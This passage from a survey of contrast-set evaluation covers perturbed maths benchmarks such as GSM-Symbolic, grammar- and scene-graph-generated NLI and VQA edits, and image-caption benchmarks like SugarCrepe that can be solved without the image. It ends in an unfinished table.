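The 5,000 questions form 50 test sets of 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten random versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier, and each model's scores varied considerably from set to set. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation above the average for the new versions. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

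Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, more broadly, that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason formally.

### Criticism of the statistics

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov challenged both the spread and the drop in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of

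√(100 × p × (1 − p)).

For Gemma2-9B, with p = 0.791, this is about 4.1. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported 3.0, so the scores varied less than they would have if every answer were an independent draw. Ivanova and colleagues think the likely reason is that all 50 sets share the same templates, some of which are always easy and some always hard.

They then tested the drop for each model separately. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results also look unreliable because, in the published table, the base versions of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 and 13 points. This is probably a copying error. Across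 sets of seven largely unrelated models, Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that somebody who understands a question should answer it correctly every time, whatever names it uses, so chance variation is itself a sign of weak reasoning. This is a reasonable point about reliability, but it does little to support the claim that models recall known solutions, since a model that had never seen GSM8K could also be erratic.

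The new questions may also be harder. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original question, and the answer ranges from 85 to 200, compared with 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step solution, that difference compounds to about 2 points, much less than the model's 8-point drop.

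Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and compared each question with its own variants, which makes smaller differences detectable. Eight models showed a significant change. The new questions had larger numbers overall, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight. When the models wrote Python code to do the arithmetic, the drop disappeared for Phi-2, which suggests that its problem was calculation. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except the repetition of learned patterns. However, the drop in these two models disappeared when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, so sensitivity to format remains a possible explanation.

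The familiar method always works on templates of this kind, so they cannot show whether a model would apply it where it no longer works. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes an easy way to change the task itself. A program rewrites the problem so that the answer is given and one of the original numbers is the unknown. In the toy question, the number of bouncy balls would be given and the model would have to find the number of building blocks.

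### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The added clauses leave the correct answer unchanged, so this is not a contrast edit in the strict sense. It tests for a different shortcut, turning every number into an arithmetic step. This shortcut usually works on the original GSM8K questions because they seldom contain spare numbers. With the added clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for all 25 models.

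However, scores may have fallen because some of the clauses were not truly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones. Scores fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. According to one rejected clause, a review had found that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost 0 to 2 points, no more than chance would explain.

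The post concludes that the models had reasonably treated the extra information as relevant. That is plausible for many of the rejected clauses, but the filter may have removed difficult questions along with ambiguous ones, because if one language model can easily identify a clause as irrelevant, others probably can too. A second model, applying the same criteria, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

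Smaller models may still be easily distracted. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) cites a study in Bangla in which irrelevant clauses lowered the scores of models with 3 to 12 billion parameters by up to 41 points, and those of models specialised in reasoning by 14 to 20.

### Newer models on harder variants

*VeRA* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites competition problems into harder ones, and reports scores for 2025 models. The table shows their percentage scores, averaged over five attempts, on old problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on a separate set called Beyond-AIME.

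| Model | AIME 1983–2001, original | AIME 1983–2001, rewritten | Beyond-AIME, original | Beyond-AIME, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.4 | 79.5 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 94.5 | 77.4 | 68.0 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 95.2 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 72.2 |

The drop of 16 to 19 points on the old AIME problems is about as large as o1-mini's on MATH. Recall could explain why there is no such drop on Beyond-AIME, since the old problems have been in circulation for decades. But three of the four models have almost the same score on both rewritten sets, so the system may produce problems of similar difficulty whatever it starts from. These results also predate any audit of the rewritten problems, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

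### Looking for recall directly

Another approach is to cut the problem short, which avoids the question of difficulty. This resembles a partial-input baseline, except that the model gets no new training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports tests that gave Qwen3 models only the beginning of each question. With 60% of the text, Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly answered 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems but none of the AIME 2025 problems. The models also did well on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, when given 80% of the text.

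A model can sometimes guess the missing words, though, especially when few are missing. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measures this with AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 13.3% of these newer problems exactly, which the paper counts as false positives. Given 60%, it completed none of them exactly, but still did so for 8.8% of the MATH-500 problems. Exact completion from 60% of the text is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised a problem's text, although it does not show whether the model would misapply the solution to an edited version.

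## Contrast sets generated from grammar rules and scene graphs

A program can generate thousands of edited maths problems because it can calculate each new answer. But it has no similar way to work out whether one sentence still contradicts another after an edit, or whether a photograph shows a wall. Gardner and colleagues therefore objected that automating such edits usually requires a model that can already do the task. They advised people to write these edits themselves and leave easier ones, such as paraphrases, to programs.

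One way to avoid the objection is to derive the new label from the old one, as one NLI system does with grammar rules. Another, available for questions about some collections of photographs, is to look up the answer in a scene graph, a description people have already written of the objects in an image and how they relate.

### From a sentence to its grammar and back

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, started from the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built grammar that covers 82.6% of the sentences in a standard collection of newspaper text. Software can use it in both directions, to turn a sentence into a representation of its structure and meaning or to turn a representation into sentences. In simplified form, the representation of "Alice saw Bob" is:

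see(e, x, y); name(x) = Alice; name(y) = Bob; tense(e) = past

Here e is the event, x is the person who sees and y is the person x sees. LIT then does the following:

1. It edits the representation. To change the tense, it replaces "past" with "future". To emphasise Alice, it adds an element for "it is ... who" and links it to Alice and to the act of seeing.
2. It generates the sentences that the grammar allows for the new representation, such as "Alice will see Bob" or "It is Alice who saw Bob". An impossible combination such as "Alice may will see Bob" produces no output.
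3. If there are several candidates, it keeps the one that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, rates as most probable.

LIT has rules for seven phenomena: yes-or-no questions, "it is ... who" sentences (it-clefts), tense and aspect, "may", negation, passives, and swapping subject and object. It can also combine the rules, for example to make a sentence both future and passive. It transformed both sentences in 19.7% of SNLI pairs and 21.0% of pairs in MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text.

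### Deriving the new label

The grammar produces a sentence but no label, so Li and colleagues wrote separate label rules for four of the phenomena. The table shows these rules applied to one of their examples.

| Edit | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alice is driving a car. | Alice is playing piano. | contradiction |
| Different tenses | Alice will be driving a car. | Alice was playing piano. | neutral |
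| "May" in the premise | Alice may be driving a car. | Alice is playing piano. | neutral |
| It-cleft | It is Alice who is driving a car. | It is Alice who is playing piano. | contradiction |
| Passive | A car is being driven by Alice. | Piano is being played by Alice. | contradiction |

Adding "may" to the premise leaves open whether Alice is driving, so the premise no longer contradicts the hypothesis about the piano. Changing the tense of one sentence also removes the contradiction, because the two sentences then describe different times. In both cases the program starts from the original label and applies a rule for how the edit changes it, so it doesn't need any information about cars or pianos.

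The rules for deriving labels have exceptions. For example, "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating" have different tenses but still contradict each other. When three experts labelled 100 transformed pairs, they agreed with the derived label for 79% of them. Agreement was 92% for edits that keep the label and 76% for edits that change it. In a separate check of 50 sentences for each of 11 types of edit, most annotators judged between 82% and 100% of the sentences to be grammatical, depending on the type.

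Li and colleagues give no label rule for negation. Negating the hypothesis does not always turn entailment into contradiction. For example, LIT turns "Five people tend sheep" into "Five people don't tend sheep", and both sentences are true of a group of ten people in which five tend sheep.

All the label-changing rules produce the label "neutral", so a model could score 100% on the label-changing items by answering "neutral" every time. A rule can break the connection between two sentences without taking account of their content, but creating an entailment requires knowing what follows from the premise. Gardner and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to edits that create an entailment.

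### Results before and after training on the edits

Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a strong model at the time, on ordinary MNLI data and tested it on original and transformed pairs. They then trained another copy with LIT's edits added to the training data. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Edit | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Transformed pairs, after training on edits |
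|---|---|---|---|
| Different tenses, one direction | 93.2 | 5.4 | 99.1 |
| Different tenses, other direction | 91.6 | 42.0 | 99.6 |
| "May" in the premise | 90.9 | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| It-cleft | 91.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Passive | 95.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 |

(The paper's text and its table of rules disagree about which tense direction is which.)

Wrong labels cannot explain scores as low as 5.4% and 15.1%, since the experts accepted about three quarters of the label-changing edits. Li and colleagues suggest that the model labels pairs according to the words the sentences share. Another possible reason is that the model saw too few similar examples in training to learn how to label these pairs. Only 0.58% of the MNLI sentences the researchers could analyse used "may", and pairs with mismatched tenses were missing.

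Training on the edits raised the scores to 99% without reducing accuracy on ordinary MNLI. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have memorised that "may" and mismatched tenses go with "neutral". The expert check makes this more likely, because a model that had learned to judge these pairs as people do should disagree with the rules' labels about as often as the experts did, but this model agreed with the labels almost every time. The comparison is rough because the experts saw only 100 pairs, drawn from several types of edit.

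They argue that the trained model has a more general ability because it also did well on combinations that were not in its training data, such as a tense change plus a passive. It scored between 76.1% and 98.4% on the four combinations. However, every combination included mismatched tenses and had the label "neutral", so the memorised rule would work there too. A better control would use pairs that contain "may" but have a different label. For example, "Alice may be driving a car" entails "Alice may be driving a vehicle".

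### Reading answers from a scene graph

GQA is a dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph, which lists the objects in it, their attributes (such as colour) and the relations between them (such as "near" or "to the left of"). The original questions were generated from these graphs. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) used the same graphs to edit the questions and find the new answers.

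One photograph shows a zebra, a fence and a puddle. The original question is "Is there a fence near the puddle?", and the answer is yes. The program matches the question to the pattern "Is there X near the Y?" and looks for a replacement for the fence. It gives priority to objects that often occur with puddles in other photographs, so that the new question is plausible. It picks a wall and checks that this photograph's scene graph doesn't contain one. The new question is "Is there a wall near the puddle?", and the answer is no.

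Other edits change a relation, so "Is the catcher to the right of an umpire?" (no) becomes "Is the catcher to the left of an umpire?" (yes). For questions about colour or position, the program chooses another object in the photograph and reads the answer from the scene graph. It skips an edit if it can't find a replacement that leaves the question answerable.

Bitton and colleagues report results on 28,968 new questions, which they made from 11,263 originals with up to five edits per question. They tested LXMERT and MAC, two of the best GQA models with public code.

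| Question type and edit | LXMERT, original | LXMERT, edited | MAC, original | MAC, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On which side is the X? (new object) | 94 | 81 | 68 | 57 |
| What colour is the X? (new object) | 69 | 62 | 49 | 49 |
| Are there X near the Y? (new object) | 98 | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| Do you see X or Y? (new object) | 95 | 65 | 88 | 53 |
| Is the X to the left of the Y? (new object) | 96 | 69 | 85 | 44 |
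| Is the X to the left of the Y? (new relation) | 93 | 55 | 71 | 38 |
| All | 84 | 67 | 65 | 52 |

The overall drops of 17 and 13 points are modest partly because colour questions, where scores fell least, make up 43% of the edited set. If all six rows counted equally, LXMERT would lose about 22 points and MAC about 23. Changing the relation caused the largest drop for LXMERT. MAC scored 38% on these yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often kept its answer when "left" became "right".

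LXMERT passed 63.4% of the contrast sets when each had one edited question and 46.1% when each had up to five, although its accuracy on the edited questions hardly changed.

Crowd workers answered 553 original questions and one edited version of each. They got 76.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the edited questions right, a much smaller drop than the models had. Bitton and colleagues attribute most of the workers' drop to errors in the scene graphs. But LXMERT scored 83.9% on the originals, higher than the workers, so it was probably relying on regularities in the annotation as well as on the photographs. Memorisation may also have raised its score, because its usual pre-training includes GQA's validation questions. Bitton and colleagues report that its accuracy on the originals was about 5 points lower when they left GQA data out of pre-training.

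### Learning the ability or learning the rule

Bitton and colleagues then added about 80,000 edited questions to the 943,000 in GQA's training data. MAC's accuracy on the edited test questions rose from 51.5% to 68.4%, and LXMERT's from 67.2% to 77.2%. On the original test questions, MAC's accuracy fell by 0.5 points and LXMERT's by 1.3. The gains were about the same when the team removed an equal number of ordinary questions from the training data, so they did not come from having more data.

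Bitton and colleagues conclude that the edited questions help models to recognise more patterns, but some of those patterns may come from the editing program. After the extra training, MAC did better on edited questions than on originals (68.4% compared with 64.4%), while people did worse on them. LXMERT also overtook the crowd workers on the edited questions. Editing a "yes" question always changes the answer to "no", so a model may learn to associate the program's usual replacements with "no". A partial-input baseline trained on the edited questions without the images could test this, but the study does not include one.

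Testing on edits from a different source is a more direct check. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) generated edits for DROP and two other reading datasets by splitting a question into reasoning steps and changing a step. They added such edits to the training data of two models, UnifiedQA and TASE, a strong DROP model. This improved both models on generated test questions but made almost no difference on the DROP questions that Gardner and colleagues had edited by hand. TASE's F1 rose from 54.8 to 66.5 on the generated questions but only from 60.4 to 61.1 on the hand-edited ones, where UnifiedQA's score went from 30.0 to 29.6.

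A model trained on some of the items a rule generates can still fail on others from the same rule. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, trained a BERT model on generated NLI pairs about quantities, where, for example, "more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years". When all the training numbers were between 30 and 49, the model did well on new pairs in that range. On pairs with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, its score stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. Rozen and colleagues think it had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. Testing it only on numbers from the training range would have made it seem to understand "more than".

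### Missing phenomena, odd sentences and wrong labels

A generated contrast set covers only phenomena that somebody has written a rule for. LIT's label-changing edits test "may" and mismatched tenses, and the GQA edits test six question types that match about 22% of the validation questions. Li and colleagues also warn that the parser is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, which leaves simpler ones in the test set. Some groups are also small, with only 236 pairs in MNLI's main development set that could be made passive.

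Negation works better in questions about pictures than in LIT, because negating a yes-or-no question reverses its answer. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) used GQA's scene graphs and almost 200 templates to generate more than 190,000 pairs of questions, including "Are there any apples in this picture?" and "Are there no apples in this picture?" Each of the six models it tested answered both questions correctly in fewer than 17% of the negation pairs, while guessing would get 25%. The models usually gave the same answer to both questions. The wording may partly explain this, since people also answer "no" to agree that there are none.

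Some generated sentences are grammatical but odd. LIT turns "The man isn't wearing a hat" into "It is not the man that a hat is being worn by", and one of its subject-object swaps produces "It is a board game that is playing a woman". A model may fail on such sentences because they are unusual, even if it can handle the phenomenon being tested. Odd wording can also reveal that an item has been edited, which is a problem for generated image captions too.

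Errors in a scene graph lead directly to wrong answers. Bitton and colleagues give three examples:

- The graph lists bananas on the right of a photograph, but there are more elsewhere, so "On which side are the bananas?" has no single answer.
- A couch is visible, but the graph doesn't include it, so the answer to whether there is a brown chair or couch is wrongly "no".
- The graph lists "windows" on a person's shirt, so the answer to whether there are any windows or fences is wrongly "yes".

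Missing objects are a particular danger because the program treats anything absent from the graph as absent from the photograph. Jimenez and colleagues reduced the risk by excluding more general names for listed objects and the objects' likely parts. If the graph lists a car, for example, the program won't ask about a tyre and assume the answer is "no". But it can still wrongly assume there is no couch if the annotators overlooked one.

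### What the rules take from earlier work

Rules and graphs only partly answer the objection about needing a solver, because people have already done the difficult work. For GQA, people recorded what was in the photographs, so the program only has to search a list. *Visual Genome* (2016) reports that more than 33,000 crowd workers contributed to the dataset that supplied the original graphs, on tasks designed to pay $6 to $8 an hour. According to *GQA* (2019), the graphs were then cleaned and extended. The English Resource Grammar took more than twenty years of work and covers only English.

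With these resources in place, new items take little time or money to produce. Bitton and colleagues generated their edits in less than a day on a laptop, and the human check took about six hours at $11 an hour. Producing items for a dataset without such annotation would take more time and money.

Geva and colleagues' method cannot work out every new answer by rule. To change "Which singer is younger, Shirley Manson or Jim Kerr?" to "older", the program needs only the old answer, because the new one must be the other singer. But if it removes a reasoning step, the old answer is little help, and a reading model has to find the new one. That model supplied 5.8% of the answers for DROP and 61.8% for HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two passages. Gardner and colleagues had predicted this dependence on a solver. Crowd workers judged 85% of the sampled DROP items and 89% of the HotpotQA items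 valid, but only 55% of the DROP items in which the program had changed the last step.

Language models can now write the scene graphs too. *SceneAlign* (2026), which uses scene graphs to build training data, generated them with GPT-4o. People checked 150 examples and found that the graphs captured every object and relation relevant to the question. This removes most of the annotation work, but a model that can list everything relevant to a question can probably also answer it.

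## Image-caption contrast sets that can be solved without the image

Some benchmarks give a model an image with two captions, one true and one altered just enough to make it false, and the model has to choose the true one. In an example from *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the true caption describes a girl dressed in white and a man dressed in black, and the false one swaps the two colours. Both captions contain the same words, so the model can't identify the true one just by checking which people and colours are in the picture.

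Most models that researchers test this way are versions of CLIP. A CLIP model converts the image and each caption separately into a list of numbers, then chooses the caption whose list is most similar to the image's.

An editor who rewrites a caption may introduce wording that reveals the correct label, so a model could solve the example without the image. The rewritten SNLI hypotheses of Kaushik and colleagues revealed their labels in the same way.

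### False captions made by rule

Three benchmarks from 2022, VL-CheckList, ARO and CREPE, used programs to make their false captions by replacing a word, swapping two words, shuffling the whole sentence or inserting "no" or "not". These rules did not ensure that the captions made sense. A reader can reject ARO's "The grass is eating the horse", VL-CheckList's "Empty zebras" and CREPE's "Right has word another word. There is a words." without seeing the image.

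Hsieh and colleagues measured the problem with two text-only models. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other model rates its grammar. Each picked the caption it scored highest, without the image. The table compares them with the best of 17 CLIP models on each task. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the accuracy expected from random guessing, which varies because some tasks offer five or six captions. All figures are percentages.

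| Benchmark and task | Guessing | Plausibility model | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced words | 16.7 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 27.6 |
| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7 | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7 | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| ARO, relations | 50.0 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 20.0 | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
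| ARO, shuffled Flickr30K captions | 20.0 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50.0 | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50.0 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50.0 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

On nine of the ten tasks, a text-only model beat every CLIP model. This is a serious fault in the benchmarks, but CLIP wasn't necessarily exploiting it. If CLIP had been good at spotting implausible captions, it would have scored much higher than 32.7% on CREPE's swaps.

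Some models can solve these contrast sets without the image. Lin and colleagues tested BLIP, a model that can write captions, by computing the probability it assigned to each caption given the photograph. BLIP scored 99.5% on the shuffled Flickr30K captions, and 99.1% when they replaced the photographs with random noise.

### Rewriting, checking and balancing

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these clues. They started from COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, and asked ChatGPT to write the false captions. The prompt gave examples and required each one to be fluent, make sense and describe a different scene. Where a swapping rule had produced "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".

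ChatGPT made the false captions by replacing, swapping or adding words. The team left out shuffled captions, because they are rarely plausible, and negated ones, because "not" would reveal which caption was false.

People then checked the altered captions against the images, because some could still be true. For instance, if "a man and a child" becomes "a man and a girl", the child in the photograph may well be a girl.

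The last step balances the plausibility and grammar scores. For each item, the program subtracts the false caption's score from the true caption's, which gives one gap for plausibility and one for grammar. It sorts the items by both gaps into a 100 × 100 grid. Every cell has a mirror cell, where both gaps have the opposite sign. The program keeps all the items in the emptier cell of each pair and randomly draws the same number from the fuller one.

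An invented example with 70 items in four cells shows the effect:

| Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| −0.3 | −0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| +0.3 | −0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| −0.3 | +0.1 | 5 | 5 |

Before balancing, choosing the more plausible caption is right for 40 + 15 = 55 of the 70 items, or 79%. Choosing the more grammatical one is right for 40 + 5 = 45, or 64%. Balancing discards 40 items in this example, and each rule is then right for 15 of the remaining 30. A rule that combines the two gaps also gets 50%, because each item it gets right in one cell is matched by an item it gets wrong in the mirror cell.

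The finished benchmark has 7,512 items. Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on each type of edit and the grammar model scored 50.0%, while people scored at least 97%. The filter guarantees that both models score near chance, so their scores are no evidence that other clues are absent.

### How much of the progress remained

NegCLIP was an earlier attempt to improve CLIP by adding false captions to its training data. To test it on both kinds of benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues used the older rules to make false captions for COCO photographs. The table compares CLIP after ordinary training on COCO with CLIP after NegCLIP training on one type of edit. SugarCrepe has no negations, so the last row uses its added words instead.

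| Edits in training | Rule-made test, CLIP | Rule-made test, NegCLIP | SugarCrepe, CLIP | SugarCrepe, NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Negations | 61.2 | 99.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

On replacements, the gain from training fell from 17 points with the rule-made captions to less than 4 with SugarCrepe's. CLIP's higher starting score on SugarCrepe doesn't explain the drop, because NegCLIP closed 96% of the gap between CLIP and people on the rule-made replacements but only 25% on SugarCrepe's. For swaps, the figures are 82% and 19%.

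Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned the artefacts. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, because the same program made the false captions for training and for the rule-made test. The last row is also weak evidence, because understanding "no" and noticing an extra object are different skills. Either way, the older benchmarks exaggerated the progress.

### Clues that survived the repair

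Audits with other text-only models show that SugarCrepe can often be solved without the image, although Stanford AIMS Lab, on its page *SugarCrepe*, calls the benchmark "non-gameable". When Lin and colleagues repeated their noise test on SugarCrepe, BLIP scored 75.9% on replacements, 77.1% on swaps and 70.9% on additions, all far above chance. With the real photographs, it scored 91% to 93%.

*A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) examined 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues trained a caption-writing model on text alone and also tested LLaMA2-13B, a general language model. In the table, only CLIP has access to the image.

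| SugarCrepe edit | CLIP | LLaMA2-13B | Caption-only model | Caption-only model, further trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Added object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| Replaced relation | 69.2 | 67.4 | 74.2 | 81.7 |
| Replaced object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
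| Swapped objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 75.2 | 72.4 |

LLaMA2's high scores on additions come largely from length. It rates a caption C by the logarithm of its probability,

log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, ..., cᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the i-th token. Every term is zero or negative, so extra words usually lower the total. The false captions in these items are the true ones with something added, and the true caption therefore tends to win. Additions make up 37% of SugarCrepe. Neither of the filter's scorers was designed to measure length.

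When Udandarao and colleagues divided each caption's total log-likelihood by its number of tokens, LLaMA2's accuracy on added objects fell to 16.3%. Accuracy this low shows as clearly as a high score that the pairs can be solved without the image, since choosing the caption LLaMA2 rejects would be right 83.7% of the time.

Length is only part of the problem, because the caption-only model still averages 71% over the five types without additions, close to CLIP's 73%. Further training on COCO captions raised the caption-only model's score on replaced objects by 13 points. One likely reason is that people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the model can use style as a clue. The extra training may also have taught it which scenes are common in COCO.

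The filter failed even against models closely related to its own grammar model. Udandarao and colleagues found that two models from the same family, trained on other tasks, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%.

CLIP's failures on SugarCrepe are still informative. The best of the 17 CLIP models got 67.5% of the object swaps right, compared with 99% for people, and a clue that CLIP doesn't use cannot explain that gap. High scores and improvements are harder to interpret. For example, *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) reports that injecting an extra signal into a frozen vision-language model raised its SugarCrepe average from 73.7% to 84.9%. The largest gain, from 47.0% to 69.3%, was on added objects, where caption length is a strong clue. Rerunning the test without the photographs would help show how much of the gain depends on them.

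### Requiring chance performance from a blind model

Developers can run the same check on any contrast set by testing a partial-input model on the finished set and requiring chance performance. The model should not be one they used for filtering. They also need to score each type of edit separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average.

A stricter blind test first trains the model on part of the test set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They applied this to benchmarks of questions about images and videos. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, which are generated from templates, a text-only Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% before training and 39.1% after. On MMStar, whose makers had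 selected questions that require the image, the same model rose from 24.2% to 29.5%. The scores before training were similar, so an ordinary blind test would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound.

Related items should stay in the same part of the data, or the model may recognise a true caption it has already seen with a different false one. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene together in one such test, a simpler blind model's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

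Even a strict check rules out only the clues that the chosen model can detect. Vera scored at chance on SugarCrepe, while the caption-only model averaged 78.8%. Brown and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lower bound on what a model could learn without the image. They add that no such test can find a clue that depends on the image and text together, like the code words Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI.

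Keeping performance without the image at chance also has a drawback. Real scenes are mostly ordinary, so a balanced set has to include unusually many items whose false caption is more plausible than the true one. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the people in a kitchen are posing, but the false caption describes them as cooking. A model that relies partly on what usually happens in kitchens will lose points here, even though this would often help it with ordinary photographs.

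### Other ways to remove the advantage

In *Auto-Comp* (2026), Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki again use rules, but they don't start from a photograph. A program chooses objects and colours, an image generator draws them, and the false caption swaps the colours or the objects. The true and false captions have the same length and structure. The researchers also tested the captions with a blind language model and describe them as free of artefacts.

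The choice of images could still introduce a bias. Only 26% of the two-object colour scenes on a white background passed the automatic checks, and the generator produced "over" more readily than "under". If the generator is also better at drawing familiar arrangements, the true captions will again tend to be more plausible.

Another solution is to use two images and two captions, as in Winoground, a benchmark of 400 such sets. Each caption is true of one image and false of the other. A text-only model ranks the same caption higher for both images, so it fails every set. Udandarao and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring.

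If a model must also match each caption to the right image, it passes only when the two correct pairings have the two highest of the four similarity scores. A model that assigns scores at random passes 16.7% of the time, because 4 of the 24 possible orders meet this condition.

Winoground's paired images come from different photographs, however, so a model might match them to their captions using a difference other than the intended one. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, made 1,776 pairs in which an image generator changed one detail of a scene, such as the colour of a tin. About 8% of the pixels differ, compared with 97% in earlier benchmarks. One of the two researchers reviewed every candidate, and they discarded 22.4%. All 22 CLIP-type models they tested scored at or below chance. Scores below chance are unsurprising for models that barely detect the edit.

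A model cannot pass these sets using only the text or only the image. However, if the generator left marks in the edited images and the edited captions had a recognisable style, a model could match the edited images with the edited captions without understanding either. The low scores suggest that these 22 models gain little from such clues, but a future model trained on similar pairs might gain more.

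## Negation and arithmetic questions written by a language model and by people

ChatGPT wrote the false captions in SugarCrepe but not the true ones, and differences in length and style helped to distinguish them. If a language model writes the question and all the edits, that clue disappears because every item has the same author. The items may still be too easy, which is hard to notice when each one looks correct.

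### Early generators of edited sentences

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built Polyjuice by training GPT-2 to edit sentences. The training data contained 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, including some that Kaushik and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues had collected from human editors. The user enters a sentence and can add a code for the kind of change and blanks that mark where it should go. The eight codes include "negation", "quantifier" and "delete". Given "It is great for kids", the negation code and a blank before "great", Polyjuice can fill in "not".

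GPT-2 then computes a log-probability for each result, and the program drops any result that scores more than 10 points below the original. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of the outputs, depending on the task, were probably written by a native speaker.

Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label, so people still have to label its output, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. Crowd workers did this for sentiment analysis, NLI and duplicate-question detection. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the edits kept the original label, and Wu and colleagues removed these to form contrast sets. They report the following percentages for the best model they tested on each task.

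| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
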